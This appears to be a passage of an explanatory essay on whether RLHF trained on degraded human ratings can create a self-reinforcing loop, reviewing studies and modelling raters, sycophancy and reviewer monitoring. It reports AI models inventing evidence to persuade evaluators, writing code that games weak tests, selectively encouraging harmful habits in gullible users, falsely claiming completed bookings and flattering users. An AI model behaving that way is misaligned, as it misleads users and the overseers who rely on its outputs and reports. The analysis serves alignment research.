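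The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and drifted into defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58% of the official tests, and its code was clear enough for evaluators to find the bug easily.

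The evidence suggests that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs because the reward measured approval instead of correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, the models became more accurate, and acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the rise, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

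That interpretation is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original study's code. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in only one of the experiments, where they found no evidence for the original claims, and they acknowledge that their own evidence isn't comprehensive.

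The original paper also gives some reasons for caution. Its table of training data lists the question and the answer options as the reading model's inputs but doesn't mention the passage. If the model had to argue about a passage it hadn't seen, inventing evidence was one of the few ways it could raise its reward. The programming reward involved no human ratings. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will probably get better at passing easy tests, which is a reason to write better tests but only indirect evidence about human feedback.

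The figures in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They show that capable evaluators who were trying hard can be much worse at judging one model's mistakes than another's. It is still not known whether normal training produces the more misleading kind of model.

### Short of time or short of attention

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had too little time, while Mitchell and colleagues write about people who lack attention or skill. These problems can look alike in the data. With ten minutes to judge a difficult program, the evaluators often looked for code that was likely to crash and then ran a few simple tests. A programmer with a whole afternoon might do the same because she is tired. In both cases, people approve programs that pass a quick check, so training would favour those programs.

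But a person in a hurry may still be concentrating. The evaluators had a financial incentive to be right and used the time they had, whereas Hanna reads only the summary at four o'clock even if nobody is rushing her. More time might have allowed the evaluators to find the fault, but it wouldn't help Hanna in June, when she no longer remembers where the shop keeps its refund records.

The team had also removed the evaluators who most resembled her, including people who agreed blindly with the model, were very careless or seemed to have used ChatGPT. It hired 45 evaluators for the reading task and 20 for programming, then kept 35 and 10 after a trial round. A company that can't screen its users this way might see more wrong outputs accepted, or might collect approvals too careless to favour any kind of output.

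The study also had no group that judged the same outputs without a time limit, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from hurrying. Shaw and Nave did vary the time limit, but it had no clear effect on how well people told good advice from bad.

### When only a few users are easy to please

In the power bank example, the wrong answer came out ahead only when more than about 38% of raters were degraded. That calculation pooled all the labels, so careful raters could outvote the rest. It assumed that the model had no information about who was rating each answer. A chatbot trained on users' reactions often does, because the users who rate its answers also wrote the messages it is answering.

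In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. They had it chat with users simulated by other language models and repeatedly retrained it on those users' positive and negative ratings.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful habit or urge. A minority approved of encouragement to indulge it, and the rest approved of sound advice. The descriptions of the minority implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even without an explicit statement in the conversation that the user was gullible.

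The power bank example shows why so few are enough. Suppose 2% of travellers are degraded and everyone rates the answer to their own question. If the model can't tell which travellers are degraded, the correct answer's lead falls only from 1 to 0.94, and training at β = 4 leaves about 0.6% of answers wrong. If it can tell, degraded travellers get the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, and everyone else gets it about 0.5% of the time. Only about 2.4% of all answers are wrong in that case, so someone who read 100 random conversations would find two or three mistakes and might dismiss them.

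Standard tests in the study often failed to show that the model had learned to exploit susceptible users. Training on the ratings often had no effect on its scores for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the exploitation, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

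Williams and colleagues also tried having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in another setting, where a chatbot was supposed to book tickets, the booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the error. Without the judge, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. With the judge, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough.

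Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward bad answers, so they assumed premise 3 and tested premise 4. Real users who are easily pleased may be harder to recognise, and their ratings would be less consistent. The researchers used no real users, partly for ethical reasons, and cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that similar effects occur with people. A year later Carroll, who had co-led the study of simulated users, co-wrote the critique that cast doubt on that evidence.

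Some milder evidence comes from real users. Meta's chatbot learned to sign off with love, which earned it heart reactions. This exploited a real pattern in how people react, but there was no sign that the chatbot singled out particular users.

Williams and colleagues expect contractors to be harder to exploit, since a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will rate its answer. If a few of a company's contractors were degraded raters, the others would probably outvote them, but a few degraded raters among its users could each receive worse answers. A coding agent might have many clues about which users are degraded raters. If Hanna approves long plans within two seconds and writes shorter messages as the day goes on, training could teach the agent to associate those signs with the kind of plan she approves.

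### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the update encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

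In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, published on 2 May, it said the update had combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

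An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if the main signal stayed the same. Suppose a user wants to quit her job tomorrow without another one lined up. The main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs ratings count for 10% of the total reward, the candid reply still leads by 0.7. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. The order changes once they count for more than a third, so a developer could increase their weight several times without changing which reply scores higher, and then reverse the order with one more increase.

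OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

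OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user ratings look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback, take testers' impressions more seriously, and let volunteers try some updates early. It kept using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

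This is the clearest public case of premise 4 at work in a major product, but the cause is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points without any further training.

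The episode also gives some support to the view that users are a safeguard, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback. But the flattery was blatant, and a version that agreed a little too often, or did so only with people who rarely complain, might have stayed in use for months.

Neither account suggests that ChatGPT's users had become worse judges. A preference for agreeable replies is enough to explain what happened, and people had that preference before ChatGPT. If AI use strengthens that preference, giving users' thumbs ratings as much weight as before would do more harm in later years.

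### Flaws that come with quality

Raters can also reward a flaw that they notice and dislike. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a model's better answers also contain something undesirable, such as promotion of a particular brand. A sensible rater still chooses the better answer. The comparison records the choice but not the reason, so the reward model can learn to reward the promotion along with the quality, and training then increases both.

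The effect appeared with several training methods and many kinds of flaw. The researchers mostly used an AI judge in place of human raters, but a survey of people found the same pattern of preferences. Using reward models that did not favour the flaw didn't solve the problem, because those models still gave higher scores to better answers, which tended to have the flaw. Methods meant to make reward models more robust reduced the flaw only by giving up some of the improvement in quality.

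The flaw spread only when flawed answers were better than clean ones, not when the two were equally good. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built this link between flaw and quality into their models, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

If they do, Hanna's case is more complicated. A coding agent's smooth plans might also be its best organised and most useful, so she could have a good reason to prefer them even in January. A company that trained on her careful choices would still get plans that left out more dangers. Rest and practice wouldn't fix this, because her judgement hasn't failed. The company would need to ask her separately whether each plan was useful and whether it disclosed the risks.

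Testing Mitchell and colleagues' argument also requires comparing training on people's judgements from before a period of AI use with training on their judgements from after it, which none of these studies did. Sharma and colleagues recorded crowdworkers' preferences at one time, and Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge two versions of a model within the same study. Researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, and OpenAI didn't report how well the people clicking its thumbs buttons could judge an answer.

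A researcher could make that comparison by having a few hundred programmers judge pairs of plans with known faults, then randomly assigning half the programmers to work with a coding agent for six months. Afterwards, everyone would judge new plans without help. If the agent group had become more likely to choose smoothly written plans that left out a danger, the researcher could train a separate model on each group's ratings and count how often each model's plans left out the danger.

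## Does the loop sustain itself, and could anyone tell?

Even that experiment would cover only one round of training. For the loop to sustain itself, the retrained model's outputs must weaken people's judgement again, which is premise 5. No study found so far has followed a model and its raters through two rounds. The closest evidence is on how agreeable answers affect the people who read them, and how those people then rate the model.

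### Flattery and the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who ask AI for advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often models take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where other members had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

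Two experiments then tested how such advice affects people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the groups with the agreeing AI scored relative to the groups with the disagreeing one.

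| What people reported afterwards | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

A single conversation changed how people judged their own conduct, and they gave better ratings to the AI that made them surer of themselves. They called the agreeing chatbot objective about as often as the disagreeing one, so many of them probably didn't realise it was flattering them.

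The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot had instructions to find fault. Some of the gap may come from people losing confidence after eight rounds of criticism. The study had no group that discussed the conflict with a neutral AI, and no group that used no AI. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect right after the conversation, so it may have faded by the next day.

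Judging a quarrel with a sister-in-law is also a different skill from judging an AI's answers. The two may be connected, since flattery increased trust in these experiments, and Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its bad advice. But nobody has tested both steps on the same people. How much people used AI affected some of their ratings but didn't significantly change the effect of the flattery, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

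### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to people's judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to search for "disempowerment potential", which covers conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs or in which the user lets the AI make a moral judgement or personal decision for them.

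Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might for example confirm a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The low rate for software is only slightly reassuring about programmers like Hanna, because the classifiers looked for distorted beliefs and surrendered personal decisions, and an earlier filter had removed purely technical work. A programmer who approved forty plans without reading them would probably not have been counted.

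The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice, which they often said they regretted. Users' ratings therefore seem to correct the model only when people notice the harm, and otherwise to reward the harmful behavior.

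Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the ratings are real approval signals of a kind that developers may train on, so they support premise 3, that mistakes in people's ratings favour particular kinds of output.

In the same rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. A self-reinforcing loop would produce such a rise, but so would several other changes. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer plain mistakes, people also leave fewer ratings about them, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.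 Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

They also ran a test relevant to premise 4, that training exploits raters' mistakes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each of 360 artificial prompts 32 times. The prompts were chosen as likely to draw out disempowering answers. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best from sets of up to 32. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more answers to pick from.

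A company's reward model therefore doesn't have to share the bias in its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on this one wouldn't have made the problem much worse, at least on these prompts. But it wouldn't have reduced the problem either, so it would do little to help if people's standards were falling for some other reason.

### Several rounds of training

Even if premise 5 is true, the loop can die out. Running the power bank example for several rounds can show how. As before, careful raters usually choose the correct answer, degraded raters usually choose the fluent wrong one, and the company trains at β = 4 from a starting model that is wrong 20% of the time.

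Now suppose that fluent wrong answers are what degrades people, so the share of degraded raters in each round equals the share of wrong answers from the previous round's model. If d is the share of degraded raters and r(d) is the correct answer's lead in reward, the next round's share is

$$d_{\text{next}} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{4r(d)}}$$

The company returns to the same starting model each time, so only the raters carry damage from one round to the next.

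| Round | Degraded raters, first company | Wrong answers after training | Degraded raters, second company | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 46% | 35% | 70% | 88% |
| 3 | 35% | 16% | 88% | 99% |
| 4 | 16% | 3% | 99% | over 99% |

The first company recovers without doing anything, while the second ends up with a model that is almost always wrong. The threshold between these outcomes is near 53%. At that point the trained model is wrong 53% of the time and so produces as many degraded raters as there were before.

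This threshold is higher than the 38% at which most labels start to favour the wrong answer. If between 38% and 53% of a company's raters are degraded, it releases a worse model than the one it started with, but its raters still improve from round to round. So a badly corrupted model doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Stronger optimisation lowers the threshold. At β = 8 it falls to about 43.5%, which would put the first company above it too.

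Recovery between rounds raises the threshold. If a tenth of the people who would have been degraded recover before they next rate anything, the threshold rises from 53% to about 57%. If more than about a fifth recover, the loop dies out from any starting point. A fixed group of raters who never use the product has the same effect in this example. If they make up a tenth of all raters, the threshold is again about 57%, and if they make up a quarter, there is no runaway.

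The first company recovered because its raters' judgement depended only on the latest model. If the loss of skill were permanent, half its raters would stay degraded and its model would still be wrong 46% of the time.

Nobody has measured what share of a company's raters are degraded, how much a worse model adds to that share, or how many people recover and how quickly. The rule connecting wrong answers to degraded raters is also invented, and it assumes a strong effect. If each wrong answer did only three quarters as much damage, the loop would always die out at β = 4. The example helps identify what to measure, but it can't show whether any real company is near the threshold.

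### Whose standards count

A power bank belongs in hand luggage even if raters come to think otherwise. But many ratings are about what people want, and people can change their minds about that without making a mistake. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for when its own actions change what people want.

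Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them, while the later Bob always wants to be shown them.

The system's goal depends on which Bob does the scoring. Two of the options are

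$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here R is the rating of step t, in which the system takes action a_t and the situation changes from s_t to s_{t+1}. The person's state of mind is θ_0 at the start and θ_t at step t. If the original Bob scores every step, the best policy is to leave him alone. If Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, because the later ratings outweigh the first. If the final Bob scores every step, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step.

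Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the last of these. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher reward by being right or by persuading them.

Most people would side with the original Bob. But the numbers could be the same if Bob were a boy who hated his first chess lesson and came to love the game, and then the later Bob would look like the better judge. Someone has to decide which kind of change is legitimate, and that can't be settled by collecting more ratings.

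Always trusting the earlier standards is also a problem, because the system would then resist changes that people had good reasons to make. Collecting fresh ratings regularly doesn't help either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories and rate them highly, so the system will appear to be doing well.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious in some cases. One goal lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. The two Bobs agree on so little that this system would do nothing. The examples are simplified, and the analysis assumes that the designer already knows how people's preferences will change. A real designer wouldn't know that, so choosing a goal would be even harder.

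The difficulty applies to only some of Hanna's ratings. In January she was right about whether a plan would delete the only record of partial refunds, which is a question of fact. But the number of minor risks a plan should list is a question of standards, and by June she may want shorter plans because she has watched the agent handle those risks well. A company that kept using her January ratings would catch the lost records, but it would also give her warnings she has sensibly stopped wanting.

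### Why ordinary checks can miss it

Reward models are usually tested on labels held back from training, but this test can't reveal a bias the raters share. In the example above, the second company's reward model predicts 64% of held-back labels in the first round, then 70%, 80% and 87%. The score rises as the raters come to agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between pairs of raters also rises, from 54% to 78%.

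The problem is going away at the first company, but its reward model's score still falls from 57% to 55% and then 52% before it improves, so anyone who looked only at the scores would worry about the wrong company.

Labels from careful raters would expose the second company's problem immediately, because its reward model would match only 27% of them. A company could collect such labels before its raters start using the product and keep them as a fixed test. But the test would go out of date as rules changed and models wrote new kinds of answers, so somebody with sound judgement would have to keep adding to it.

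Existing preference data won't help much in finding out what went wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to researchers usually contain prompts, answers and choices, often with timestamps, but don't always identify the rater. They seldom record workload, breaks or what the rater saw earlier in the day. Without those records, nobody can check whether people chose differently after six hours of work, let alone after six months of using a coding agent.

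### Monitoring the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to measure how well people review AI output and to protect their ability to do it. They list about two dozen ways to do this but test none of them. Some have been studied in other kinds of work and others are new, but none has been shown to protect a model's training.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost | Effect on privacy |
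|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Research on airport baggage screeners, and one trial with testers of a coding agent | Writing realistic faults and making sure they do no damage | Records who missed what |
| Review time compared with complexity | Research on AI-assisted decisions under time pressure | Low, if the software already logs times | Records each person's pace all day |
| Link between fatigue and the model's style | None, since the idea is new | Analysis of many sessions | Requires estimates of how tired people are |
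| Breaks | Experiments on vigilance | Working time | Little |
| Rotation between tasks | Research on monitoring automated systems | Staff trained for several tasks | Little |
| Regular work without AI | No trial cited | Slower work | Little, unless someone scores the results |

Planted errors give the most direct evidence. An employer could give Hanna a plan that drops the refund records without saying so, and the software would block the change if she approved it. Anthropic did much the same when it replaced one request in each tester's session with a dangerous command. Reviewers who miss a planted error could then take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that checks like this work even when the reviewer's judgement is failing, but whoever writes the errors still needs good judgement.

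Review time is easier to collect. A careful reader should take longer over a plan with forty steps than over one with four. If Hanna spends ten seconds on each, or if her reviews get faster while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped reading, or she may have learned which plans are safe. Her review times would look much the same either way, but comparing them with her results on planted errors would help show which explanation is right.

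The proposal about style addresses the loop most directly. A developer would track whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue. If plans written late in the day listed fewer dangers than morning plans for similar work, the agent might have learned to adapt to tired people. A simpler explanation is that people save easy tasks for the afternoon or ask for shorter plans then. To rule this out, the developer could give the agent identical tasks with message histories from rested and tired users.

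This check would detect an agent that treats tired people differently, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation did with its gullible users. But it would miss an agent that had started writing smooth plans for everybody, because its style would be the same all day. In the example with several rounds, every user gets the same model, so the check would detect nothing at either company.

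Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge people's performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. If Hanna's bonus depended on her review times, she could leave each plan open while she did something else. And if a company gives its agent a running estimate of how tired each user is, perhaps to make the agent more considerate, training could teach the agent to use that estimate to win approvals.

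How much privacy users lose depends on whether a company wants to measure Hanna or its users in general. Suppose programmers once caught 70% of planted faults and now catch 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a company needs about 90 planted faults before the drop and 90 after. At one planted fault per working day, Hanna would take more than four months to see 90, while a hundred programmers would together see that many in a day.

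A developer that wants to protect its training data needs only the group's results, so it could delete the names and still notice a decline quickly. Hanna's employer has to decide whether she needs a rest, so it would have to keep her name on the results and, to notice a decline in her work, either wait months or fill her day with fake plans.

### Breaks, rotation and unaided work

Measures that protect people's judgement need much less data about those people. Breaks are the best supported of these measures, since even pauses of a few minutes usually improve performance. Three minutes of breaks an hour would take up 5% of working time. But breaks mainly reduce fatigue, which alone is unlikely to carry damage from one round of training to the next.

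Rotation could mean moving people between different tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. The second kind overlaps with regular unaided work, in which people do the underlying job themselves often enough to keep the skill. Bainbridge suggested something similar for plant operators in 1983. These measures address lost skill, the kind of damage most likely to keep a loop going, but there is little direct evidence about how much practice people need. Hanna could spend half a day each week, a tenth of her working time, writing code without the agent, but nobody knows whether that would be enough for her to remember in June where the shop keeps its refund records.

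Hanna's employer would bear the cost of her unaided work, while the company that makes the agent would get the more reliable approvals. That company can't order its customers to take breaks from the agent, and it may lose some of them if it slows them down.

The developer could instead pay a panel of programmers to keep working without the agent and to rate its plans. If their ratings made up enough of the training data, they could raise the threshold for a runaway. Ratings kept out of training could serve as the independent test that ordinary checks lack. The panel would become more expensive as fewer programmers worked without AI, and its members would tend to keep the standards of people who had never used the agent. When the panel disagreed with users about a plan, the developer would still have to find out whether the users had missed a fault or had learned something the panel hadn't.
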